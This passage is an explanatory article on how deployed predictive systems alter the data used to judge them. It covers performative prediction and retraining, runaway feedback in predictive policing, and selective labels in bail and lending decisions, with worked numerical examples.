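# How deployed AI systems change the data used to judge them

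## How a deployed system changes the evidence about itself

Banks, hospitals, police forces and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs attention first, where a patrol goes or what appears on a screen. Most of these systems contain a predictive model, a program that developers have fitted to past records ("training") so that it can estimate, for example, the chance that a new borrower will default. Once the system is in use, its operators collect newer records, compare them with the predictions and often fit the model again ("retraining"). Auditors rely on much the same records. These practices all assume that the system did not affect the records. That assumption is safe for weather forecasts but often fails for predictions about people, because somebody acts on the prediction before the outcome occurs.

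*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses car navigation as one of its guiding examples. A concert ends, an accident has half blocked the main road, and the app estimates that a country lane will be quicker. Hundreds of drivers take the lane, and it jams. If the travel times from their phones then go into the data behind the app's next estimates, the result is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's decisions change the data that it later learns from or that others use to judge it.

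Suppose the company checks its product each month by comparing predicted and actual arrival times for a sample of a thousand trips. This is a periodic output review, an audit that scores a sample of a system's outputs, or the outcomes that follow them, at set intervals. If the app's predictions now account for the jam, it predicts forty minutes on the lane, the drive takes forty minutes, and the review scores the prediction as accurate. The review doesn't measure the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or cases under a different decision or with no system. Everybody might have been home in twenty-five minutes if the cars had been spread over both roads, but the sample can't show this because nobody drove under those conditions.

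### Four routes from decisions to evidence

A system's decisions can determine whose outcomes are recorded. They can also change the outcomes themselves, the people or the inputs, the labels, or the standard that graders use for scoring. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes finer distinctions by breaking automated decision-making into stages: a person arrives from the population, has certain real characteristics, shows certain measurable features, receives a decision and produces an outcome, and the resulting record may go back into the model. The paper defines a separate loop for each stage that a decision can feed back into and change. These five loops cover every route above except a change in the standard.

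A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the work only of people it hires. Pagan and colleagues call this the ML (machine learning) model feedback loop, because the decision controls which data reach the model. The resulting records have selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through. The usual statistical correction is inverse probability weighting, which weights each observed case by one divided by its chance of entering the records, so a borrower who had a one-in-ten chance of getting a loan counts as ten such applicants. This fails for any group whose chance was zero, because the records contain nobody from that group to weight.

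Lending decisions can also change outcomes. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues call this the outcome feedback loop, and add that the loop closes only if the altered outcome returns as data for training or validation. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines a related term, outcome performativity, to mean that the outcome depends causally on both the features of the case and the prediction made about it. The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling because it helps cause the default it predicts. A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. When the help works, the pupil graduates and the warning is recorded as a false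 alarm. A reviewer who scores predictions against outcomes will therefore tend to overrate the harmful bank model and underrate the useful school model.

Three of the five feedback loops change the people a system serves or the inputs it receives. In a sampling feedback loop, the system's decisions affect who uses it next. When speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, later recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the product gets even worse for those who left. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender served 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Users who did not receive the relevant recommendation quit, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 members to 89. An individual feedback loop changes the person, as when recommended news articles shift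 a reader's opinion. A feature feedback loop changes only what the system can measure about the person. For instance, the time someone spends looking at a video depends on which videos the platform showed them, even if their interests stay the same. Credit applicants can also change these measurements deliberately, by opening several credit lines to look more creditworthy than they are.

Auditors need to distinguish a shifted measurement, which can in principle be corrected, from a real change in the person. The feature loop can also reduce errors. In another simulation, the recommender at first underestimated one group's interest, and the loop gradually corrected the estimate.

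Finally, a deployed system can influence the people who score it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that helps developers grade a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. They kept refining the criteria as they read more outputs, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern among domain experts and lay users, who adapted and expanded their criteria in response to the outputs. Neither result proves that standards change over months of use, and a grader who revises a bad criterion may well be improving it. But if the standard depends on the outputs, two scores from different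 dates may not measure the same thing. Pagan and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for this. The closest is the outcome loop, except that here the standard changes even if the thing being measured does not.

Several feedback loops can run at once. Pagan and colleagues point out that a lending decision may affect a person's real creditworthiness, their credit score, whether they repay, which cases reach the training data and who applies. These loops require only that decisions affect the data, and they can occur without intent on the system's part or manipulation by anyone else.

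### Performative prediction

The mathematical treatment of these loops dates from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). Prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. A 2023 survey with the same main title, by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, without sudden jumps, there is still some forecast that comes true after publication.

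Perdomo and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning using what they call the distribution map. Let θ (theta) stand for the adjustable numbers inside a model, so each value of θ is a particular model. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single distribution of data, D. Here the distribution depends on the model, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying θ. The same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models were deployed before it. This is a simplification wherever past decisions still affect people.

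R(θ, D) is the expected error of model θ on data D. Historical risk, R(θ, D₀), is the model's expected error on data D₀ that it did not influence. Deployment risk, R(θ, D(θ)), is its expected error on data produced while it is in use; Perdomo and colleagues call this the performative risk. *Performative Prediction made practical*, from ICLR Blogposts, illustrates the difference with a bank engineer whose model does very well on the test data but performs worse some months later, because repeat applicants have adjusted their finances to suit it.

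There are also two senses in which a model can be the best available. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θₛ = arg min over θ of R(θ, D(θₛ)),

where "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data which that other model would itself produce:

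θₒ = arg min over θ of R(θ, D(θ)).

To check stability, an operator compares candidate models on the same fixed data, so it is enough to refit the model on existing records and see whether it changes. Optimality is far harder to certify because each candidate must be judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data don't contradict the model even though a better one may exist.

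Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced, so that θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of R(θ, D(θₜ)). Whether this sequence settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε (epsilon) limits how far the data distribution can move when the model moves by one unit. The curvature γ (gamma) says how sharply the error rises as a model departs from its best fit. The smoothness β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

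ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how steeply error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Without some such condition, it may never converge. Suppose a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

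### A lender whose forecast comes true

Suppose that 4% of a lender's borrowers default without a model. The lender then introduces a model that forecasts the default rate, and sets interest charges based on the forecast. The charges cause some borrowers to default, so the actual rate becomes 4% plus half the predicted rate. The first model, trained on the old records, predicts 4%, and the rate rises to 4% + 2% = 6%. After the lender retrains on the new records, the model predicts 6%, and the rate rises to 4% + 3% = 7%, and so on.

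| Round | Forecast | Defaults that follow | Forecast error (percentage points) | Defaults with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 2 | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% | 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 7% | 7.5% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.75% | 0.25 | 4% |
| Limit | 8% | 8% | 0 | 4% |

A periodic output review that compares forecasts with defaults would show steady improvement because the error halves every round, even as defaults rise. In the limit, the forecast is exactly right, but it causes half the defaults. The last column of the table shows the counterfactual, which no borrower's file contains once the model is in use.

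If the lender scores a forecast by its squared error, γ and β in the theorem are both 2, so the condition reduces to ε < 1. The sensitivity ε is one half here, so each retraining halves the distance to 8%. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the general form, in which the outcome equals a fixed part plus b times the prediction. The stable forecast is the fixed part divided by 1 − b, in this case 4% / (1 − 0.5) = 8%. If the forecast is self-defeating, with b = −0.5, the predictions would swing from 4% to 2% to 3% and settle near 2.7%. With b = 1 there is no stable forecast, and every retraining adds four percentage points for as long as the formula holds. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even under very strong feedback, though the forecast then falls short of the outcomes by a constant factor.

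The figure of one half is illustrative. Perdomo and colleagues ran a credit simulation on real financial records, but they chose how the applicants would react. The simulation therefore tests the mathematics but gives little evidence of how strongly actual borrowers respond.

The stable forecast of 8% is not the optimal one. Let each borrower's error be the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable forecast, the average error is 0.0736. If the lender had forecast zero for everyone, defaults would have stayed at 4% and the average error would have been 0.04, the lowest this lender can reach. The zero forecast is wrong, since 4% of borrowers still default, but its error is lower because fewer borrowers default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this mechanism steering, as opposed to learning, because the error falls when the forecast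 makes the outcomes themselves easier to predict.

A model that steers outcomes need not benefit anyone. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. If heads has a 70% chance before any influence and the strength of the feedback, ε, is 0.2, the stable model predicts 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts about 83%, while heads comes up about 77% of the time. It overstates the chance of heads because doing so makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal. This is compatible with Perdomo and colleagues' earlier result that the two lie close together, because their bound on the gap widens in proportion to ε. Neither stability nor optimality measures whether the borrowers are better off.

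Feedback can also mislead when its strength, b, differs between groups. Suppose two groups of borrowers would both default at 4% with no model, but the first has savings, so its b is 0.2, while the second group's is 0.5. By Hardt's formula, the stable forecasts are 5% and 8%. The recorded default rates will match these forecasts, and someone reading the records would conclude that the second group had been riskier all along.

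Hardt shows that, under constant conditions, two successive retrainings are enough to reveal the feedback loop. The lender's forecasts went from 4% to 6% to 7%. The second increase was half the first, so b is one half, and the fixed part is 6% − 0.5 × 4% = 4%. The lender can therefore calculate the counterfactual from its own logs. But the calculation assumes that b and the fixed part stay the same between rounds, so a recession would make it unreliable. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) separate shifts in the data that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from those caused by the model's deployment. The two can look identical in a column of default rates.

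Sampling error makes matters worse because a chance error in one round's model changes the next round's data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked out how these errors accumulate in policy decisions and in language-model systems that help produce their own training data. In their experiments, conventional confidence regions, which account only for the current round's sampling error, failed to contain the stable model much more often than their stated confidence level implied.

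## Predictive policing and crime records that follow the patrols

The lender's feedback loop worked by changing how many borrowers defaulted. A police force can have a feedback loop even if the amount of crime never changes, because patrols affect how much of it is recorded. Burglary victims usually have reason to call the police wherever the patrols are, but a drug sale may be recorded only if an officer happens to see it.

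Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, so that commanders can send patrols there. The most studied product, PredPol, borrows its formula from earthquake research, where one shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted rate of incidents in area r at time t as

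λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over all earlier incidents recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast at once by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that depends on ω. Added up over time, one record contributes θ expected incidents. The formula has no term for where officers were looking, so an extra record raises the forecast by the same amount whether crime increased or a patrol happened to be there.

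Ensign and colleagues distinguish discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrols the software directed, from reported incidents, which residents phone in. Only discovered incidents depend directly on the forecast, and they are a small part of crime records overall. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of reports from victims or witnesses at about 80% and the share from police at the scene at about 6%. The police share is much larger for crimes without a victim who might call, such as drug possession.

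### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how PredPol's published algorithm would handle drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug use is a useful test case because health surveys measure it without involving the police. They combined a national survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. The estimates were fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents as in the places outside them.

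Given these records, the algorithm would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents in 2011, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm only reproduced a skew already in the records, so this result involves no feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and used the increased counts in later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted places and elsewhere then kept growing. The 20% was their assumption, so the simulation doesn't measure how much extra crime real patrols record.

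PredPol's defenders objected that the company used neither drug offences nor arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included incidents that led to no arrest, and that all police data reflect uneven police attention or uneven reporting. On this argument, even a representative record would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts and found more crime where they went. The argument is sound if patrols add records, and how many they add depends on the type of crime.

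### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. They modelled it as a Pólya urn, which contains a red ball for each incident recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in whichever area the patrol visits, an assumption that favours the police.

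If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols. Instead, the long-run share of red balls is random, with distribution Beta(n₁, n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every split equally likely. The two Oakland areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379 incidents. Starting from those counts, the first area's share would almost certainly settle between 57% and 66%, even if the areas were identical. More patrolling doesn't correct this, because each area gains records in proportion to how often the officer visits it. An officer who chose the area by tossing a fair coin would learn that the rates were equal.

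Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. If B's current share of the balls is x, the next ball to enter the urn is B's with probability

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

This is greater than x for every share between 0% and 100%. At x = 50% it is 52.4%, and at x = 90% it is 90.8%. B's share therefore drifts upwards, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B gets all the patrols.

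Reaching the long-run result can take a very long time, however. If the urn starts with many balls, half of each colour, and no record ever expires, the formula implies that B's records must grow about 31-billion-fold before its share reaches 90%. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, and so does discarding old records, because new ones then make up more of the total. PredPol trains on a limited window of recent data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, and ran the urn for 1,000 simulated days with Lum and Isaac's Oakland estimates. The area with the most records had 3.69 estimated drug-use incidents a day and the area with the second most had 2.82, so sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area would match those rates. The model ended up sending 100% of patrols there, and did the same when the second area was a randomly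 chosen one with only seven past records, where the correct figure was 61.0%.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas regardless of where the officer is. Let w be the weight on discovered incidents and 1 − w the weight on reported ones, and let λ_A and λ_B be the true crime rates. If A gets a share x of the patrols, its expected new records are λ_A(1 − w + wx) and B's are λ_B(1 − wx). The urn settles where A's share of the new records equals its share of the patrols:

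x = λ_A(1 − w + wx) / [λ_A(1 − w + wx) + λ_B(1 − wx)].

For Oakland's two busiest areas, weighting reported and discovered incidents equally gives about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. Giving discovered incidents 90% of the weight raises the result to about 78%. Including reports prevents the runaway but leaves a lasting exaggeration that grows as the records rely more on patrols. The exaggeration disappears only if the software ignores discovered incidents or the two areas have the same crime rate, in which case there is little point in forecasting.

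### Dropping records to correct the loop

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police patrol the area. If A gets a share p of the patrols, it produces discovered records at the rate pλ_A, and B produces them at the rate (1 − p)λ_B. They keep each record from A with probability 1 − p and each record from B with probability p. The rates become p(1 − p)λ_A and p(1 − p)λ_B, so their ratio is the true one, λ_A to λ_B.

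For example, suppose areas A and B both have a 10% crime rate, but A gets 90% of the patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, which leaves about nine from each. This method closely resembles inverse probability weighting, but it discards surplus records instead of giving them less weight. Crime reports from residents do not need to be thinned in this way.

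A police force could apply the filter without access to the vendor's code, because the filter changes only the input. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run and missed the true crime rates, while the filtered forecasts fluctuated around those rates. But the filter discards data, including 82 of the 100 discovered crimes in the example above. And if A already gets every patrol, police discover no crimes in B, so the filter has no discovered records from B to keep.

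The correction also assumes that discovery and reporting both reflect the actual amount of crime. It adjusts for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If officers in A record the offences they encounter at twice the rate of officers in B, the filtered data will attribute two-thirds of the crime to A even when both areas have the same amount.

Vendors say their software relies on victims' reports, but reporting rates vary between districts too. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of victims in the survey who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. They then trained a PredPol-type model on the reported crimes alone and had it choose 50 hot spots a day. Usaquén, which had the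 lowest reporting rate and the highest rate of victimisation, got about 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126%.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate made the number of hot spots roughly right, but often put them in the wrong places. A district-wide rate can't show which streets the missing reports would have come from. Akpinar and colleagues didn't simulate patrols, so the bias they found is in the input data and doesn't come from a feedback loop. Their result undermines the idea that a police force can avoid the problem just by leaving out arrests. The bias also doesn't divide neatly between rich and poor districts, since Usaquén is one of the wealthiest in Bogotá.

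### Evidence from real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had spare time on shift. The boxes were chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst, assigned at random each day, and officers did not know which. The racial and ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Officers made roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company.

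The trial is good evidence about the immediate effect of switching from an analyst's map to an algorithm's, but it doesn't test the long-run loop, because analyst days and algorithm days alternated at random in the same divisions. Anything patrols added to the records on algorithm days became part of the history used for both maps. If the records had drifted towards certain neighbourhoods, both maps would have drifted with them. The forecasts also covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims mostly report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for discretionary crimes or arrest data, and say they could not tell whether the arrests on both kinds of day were biased to begin with.

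*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compared boxes that PredPol marked for patrol with similar places that got no directed patrols. In November 2019, a large American police agency added two types of burglary to the crimes it used for its forecasts, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept computing the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could estimate what would have happened in a box without directed patrols. Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or roughly 30%, with no sign that it had moved to adjacent boxes. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly doubling, and there was weaker evidence that traffic incidents rose. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. The Los Angeles comparison could not have revealed this disparity if the analysts' maps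 had the same effect.

Whether the loop weakens or reinforces a forecast depends on the crime. A burglary forecast partly defeats itself, because the patrol deters burglars, the records fall and the software may send the patrol elsewhere. Forecasts that rely on gunshot calls, as this agency's did in part, are partly self-fulfilling. A force can limit the danger by choosing crimes that police would learn about without a patrol. The Pittsburgh experiment in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) selected its hot spots from serious violent crimes for this reason. According to Akpinar and colleagues, its 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, so a feedback loop would have had very little to amplify.

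### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Police departments directed patrols to hot spots long before PredPol existed, so a fair assessment has to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) did this with crime records from Baltimore. It simulated PredPol and two hot-spot maps, which estimate crime density by smoothing past incidents. One map used the latest month of records and the other used a year or more. Each method placed officers for 300 days, and the crimes those officers detected went into the next day's data. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime, two had a 75% chance, and so on. The study ran the simulation in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or aggravated assault only)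 and whether residents' reports were included.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by their average share of officers, and in six when measured by officers relative to crime. But its bias grew faster on most measures. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods increased in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate method in six settings, a reversal that an evaluation reporting only the averages would have missed.

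The direction of the bias also depended on which crime records were used. PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assault records, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crime records. In the latter case, it over-policed places such as Mount Vernon and Canton relative to their share of crime. In some runs the racial gap shrank for a time because officers were moving away from the group that had received more of them at the start, so an auditor who checked during that period would see a system becoming fairer. If the movement continued, the gap would close and then reopen, with the other group receiving more officers.

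These tendencies come from a simulation in which Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of its crimes, gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, and left out deterrence, which Jabri found to be substantial. They stopped the simulation at 300 days. The faster growth of PredPol's bias is a reason to expect worse results after that, but they did not observe them.

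### Checking forecasts against discovered crime

Suppose an auditor reviews the urn model for Oakland's two busiest areas, using only discovered incidents. Each month the auditor compares the busier area's forecast share of crime, which is also its share of patrols, with its share of the crimes officers discovered. The area's true share of crime stays at 56.7%.

| Forecast and patrol share | Share of discovered crime | Error the auditor sees (percentage points) | Excess over the true share (percentage points) |
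|---|---|---|---|
| 61.6% | 67.8% | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 84.0% | 4.0 | 23.3 |
| 95% | 96.1% | 1.1 | 38.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 43.3 |

The first row uses the starting counts of 609 and 379. As patrols concentrate, the measured error falls to zero while the real misallocation grows almost ninefold. At every review before the last, the auditor would also have some reason to conclude that the busier area needed even more patrols, because its share of discovered crime was above the forecast.

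Reported crimes are a better measure, though not a neutral one. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared Geolitica's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there and found that less than 1% of the forecasts were right. Geolitica was called PredPol until 2021. Deterrence can lower this score, because a forecast counts as a miss if the patrols it prompts prevent the predicted burglary, but an effect of the size Jabri measured could not explain a figure that low.

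An auditor can also examine the records themselves. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that groups areas with similar crime patterns and flags those whose reporting profile differs from the rest of their group. The method doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from a flagged area's records. And if all the areas in a group under-report to the same degree, none of them will stand out.

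## Bail and lending, where outcomes are seen only for people accepted

When a court detains a defendant or a bank turns down a loan applicant, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released or given the loan. Police have a second source of data, because burglary victims still report crimes in districts without patrols.

After an arrest, an American judge may release the defendant, attach conditions such as supervision, set bail, or order detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for these decisions. The tools estimate the chance of misconduct before trial, which usually means missing a court date or being arrested again. Developers fit them to past cases, but the labels cover only defendants who were released, since only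 they had the opportunity to commit misconduct. Defendants who can't afford bail stay in jail, so their outcomes are missing too.

### What the judge saw and the file omits

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and criminal record. At the hearings, the judge notices that 600 of them have a relative or an employer in the courtroom. The judge releases those 600, and 10% of them commit misconduct. The judge detains the other 400, of whom 40% would have committed misconduct if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts 10% for everyone with this file, and it passes any test that uses other released defendants. The correct figure for all 1,000 is

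0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%.

Inverse probability weighting doesn't help here. It scales the 600 released defendants up to 1,000 and their 60 cases of misconduct up to 100, so the rate is still 10%. Weighting can correct for differences recorded in the file, such as judges releasing fewer people with felony convictions. But these two groups differ in a factor missing from the file that affects both the decision and the outcome, which statisticians call unobserved confounding.

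The court's later records will reveal only some of the model's mistakes. If the court trusts the model and releases all 1,000 defendants, misconduct rises to 22%, and the next review shows that the prediction was too low. If a tool wrongly rates a group as dangerous and judges detain everyone in it, the court has no outcomes to record for that group, so neither retraining nor a review of outcomes can reveal the error. A reviewer who tracks misconduct among released defendants may see an improvement when a court detains more people, whether or not those people were dangerous.

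Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. A developer could then report satisfactory accuracy to a regulator without having tested the tool on any of the people it harmed.

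### Contraction

Some courts assign judges by rota, so which judge a defendant gets is unrelated to the case. This is quasi-random assignment, and it gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. Judges still differ in how many they release. Suppose three judges each handle 1,000 cases:

| Judge | Released | Misconduct cases | Misconduct among the released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 261 | 29% |
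| B | 800 | 208 | 26% |
| C | 700 | 168 | 24% |

An auditor wants to know whether an algorithm would do better than Judge C at the same release rate of 70%. The auditor can't test the algorithm on C's own cases, because it would release some people C detained, whose outcomes are unknown. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses the cases of the most lenient judge, here Judge A. The algorithm ranks the 900 people Judge A released by predicted risk, and the auditor removes the 200 riskiest, leaving 700 people with known outcomes. If 120 of the 200 had committed misconduct, 141 cases of misconduct remain, compared with 168 for Judge C. The failure rate is 14.1% of all defendants under the algorithm and 16.8% under Judge C.

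In general, if the most lenient judge handled n cases and released R people, and the target release rate is r, the auditor removes the R − rn of them with the highest predicted risk. The failure rate is the number of misconduct cases among those left, divided by n. The method can't test release rates above that judge's, in this case 90%, and the result is noisy if the judge handled few cases.

Contraction tests the algorithm as a second screen after a lenient judge, so the algorithm also gets credit for the 100 detentions Judge A had already ordered, perhaps for reasons that were not in the files. Working alone, the algorithm might have released 40 of those people, along with 660 of the ones A released. The 40 could have added between zero and 40 cases of misconduct, a range wider than the algorithm's apparent advantage of 27 cases.

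Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the quasi-random assignment of judges in a much larger study of bail decisions. In one of their policy simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They found that an algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These estimates assume that courts would follow the algorithm. They also depend on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their evaluation under different assumptions about how often those defendants would have failed to appear in court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving on the rules of thumb that evaluators use for this problem.

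### Extrapolating to full release

If a judge released every defendant, the outcome for each would be known. If defendants were also assigned to judges quasi-randomly, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a good estimate of the rate for all defendants in the city. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimate this rate for New York City. None of the 265 judges in their data released everybody, but some released 85% or more. They plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

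For the three judges above, a straight line fitted to 24%, 26% and 29% gives about 31% at full release. A curve through all three points that keeps bending at the same rate gives 33%. Nobody has outcomes from a judge who released everyone, so the data can't show which estimate is right.

Arnold and colleagues used the same method to estimate other averages, such as the share of all defendants who both have a felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. These averages are enough to fit any linear risk score, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each characteristic. Most tools that courts use are linear.

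They also used the averages to measure discrimination, which they define as a difference in average risk scores between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. For a linear score, this difference is

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ,

where βₖ is the weight the score gives to characteristic k, and Γₖ is the racial gap in that characteristic among people with the same misconduct potential. For example, suppose that Black defendants are eight percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, perhaps because of bias in past policing. If a conviction adds ten points to the risk score, this characteristic alone adds 0.8 points to the gap. The remedy is to subtract Γₖ from characteristic k for every Black defendant before fitting the score, which removes the gap from each characteristic in turn.

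The study covers 567,687 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of the defendants, and 30% of those released committed misconduct. A conventional score, fitted only to released defendants, rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) riskier than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues then changed the score in two steps:

| Risk score | Racial gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error compared with the conventional score |
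|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 | – |
| Corrected for selective labels | 2.7 | about 12.5% lower |
| Also adjusted for racial gaps in the characteristics | 0 | 12.1% lower |

Correcting for selective labels made the score more accurate but hardly changed the racial gap, which came from the characteristics themselves. Removing the gap then reduced accuracy very little. The adjustment sets the gap to zero by construction, so the zero in the last row is not an independent test. Arnold and colleagues calculated the errors from the extrapolated averages, so the gain in accuracy depends on the extrapolation too. The adjusted score uses race explicitly, which may expose a court to a claim of disparate treatment, while the conventional score may expose it to a claim of disparate impact.

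The extrapolation relies on three assumptions. First, judges must get similar defendants, at least within the same courtroom and shift at the same time of year. Arnold and colleagues checked whether lenient judges had defendants with different recorded characteristics and found no significant overall difference (p = 0.12). Second, a judge must affect misconduct only through the decision to release or detain. This assumption would fail if lenient judges also set conditions that made people more likely to come back to court. Third, the trend line must have the right shape between the release rates of the most lenient judges and a release rate of 100%.

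For the score corrected only for selective labels, the choice of shape changed the size of the estimated racial gap in New York but not its direction. The gap was 2.1 percentage points with a straight line, 2.7 with the flexible curve that Arnold and colleagues preferred, and 4.2 with a quadratic curve.

### Reporting a range

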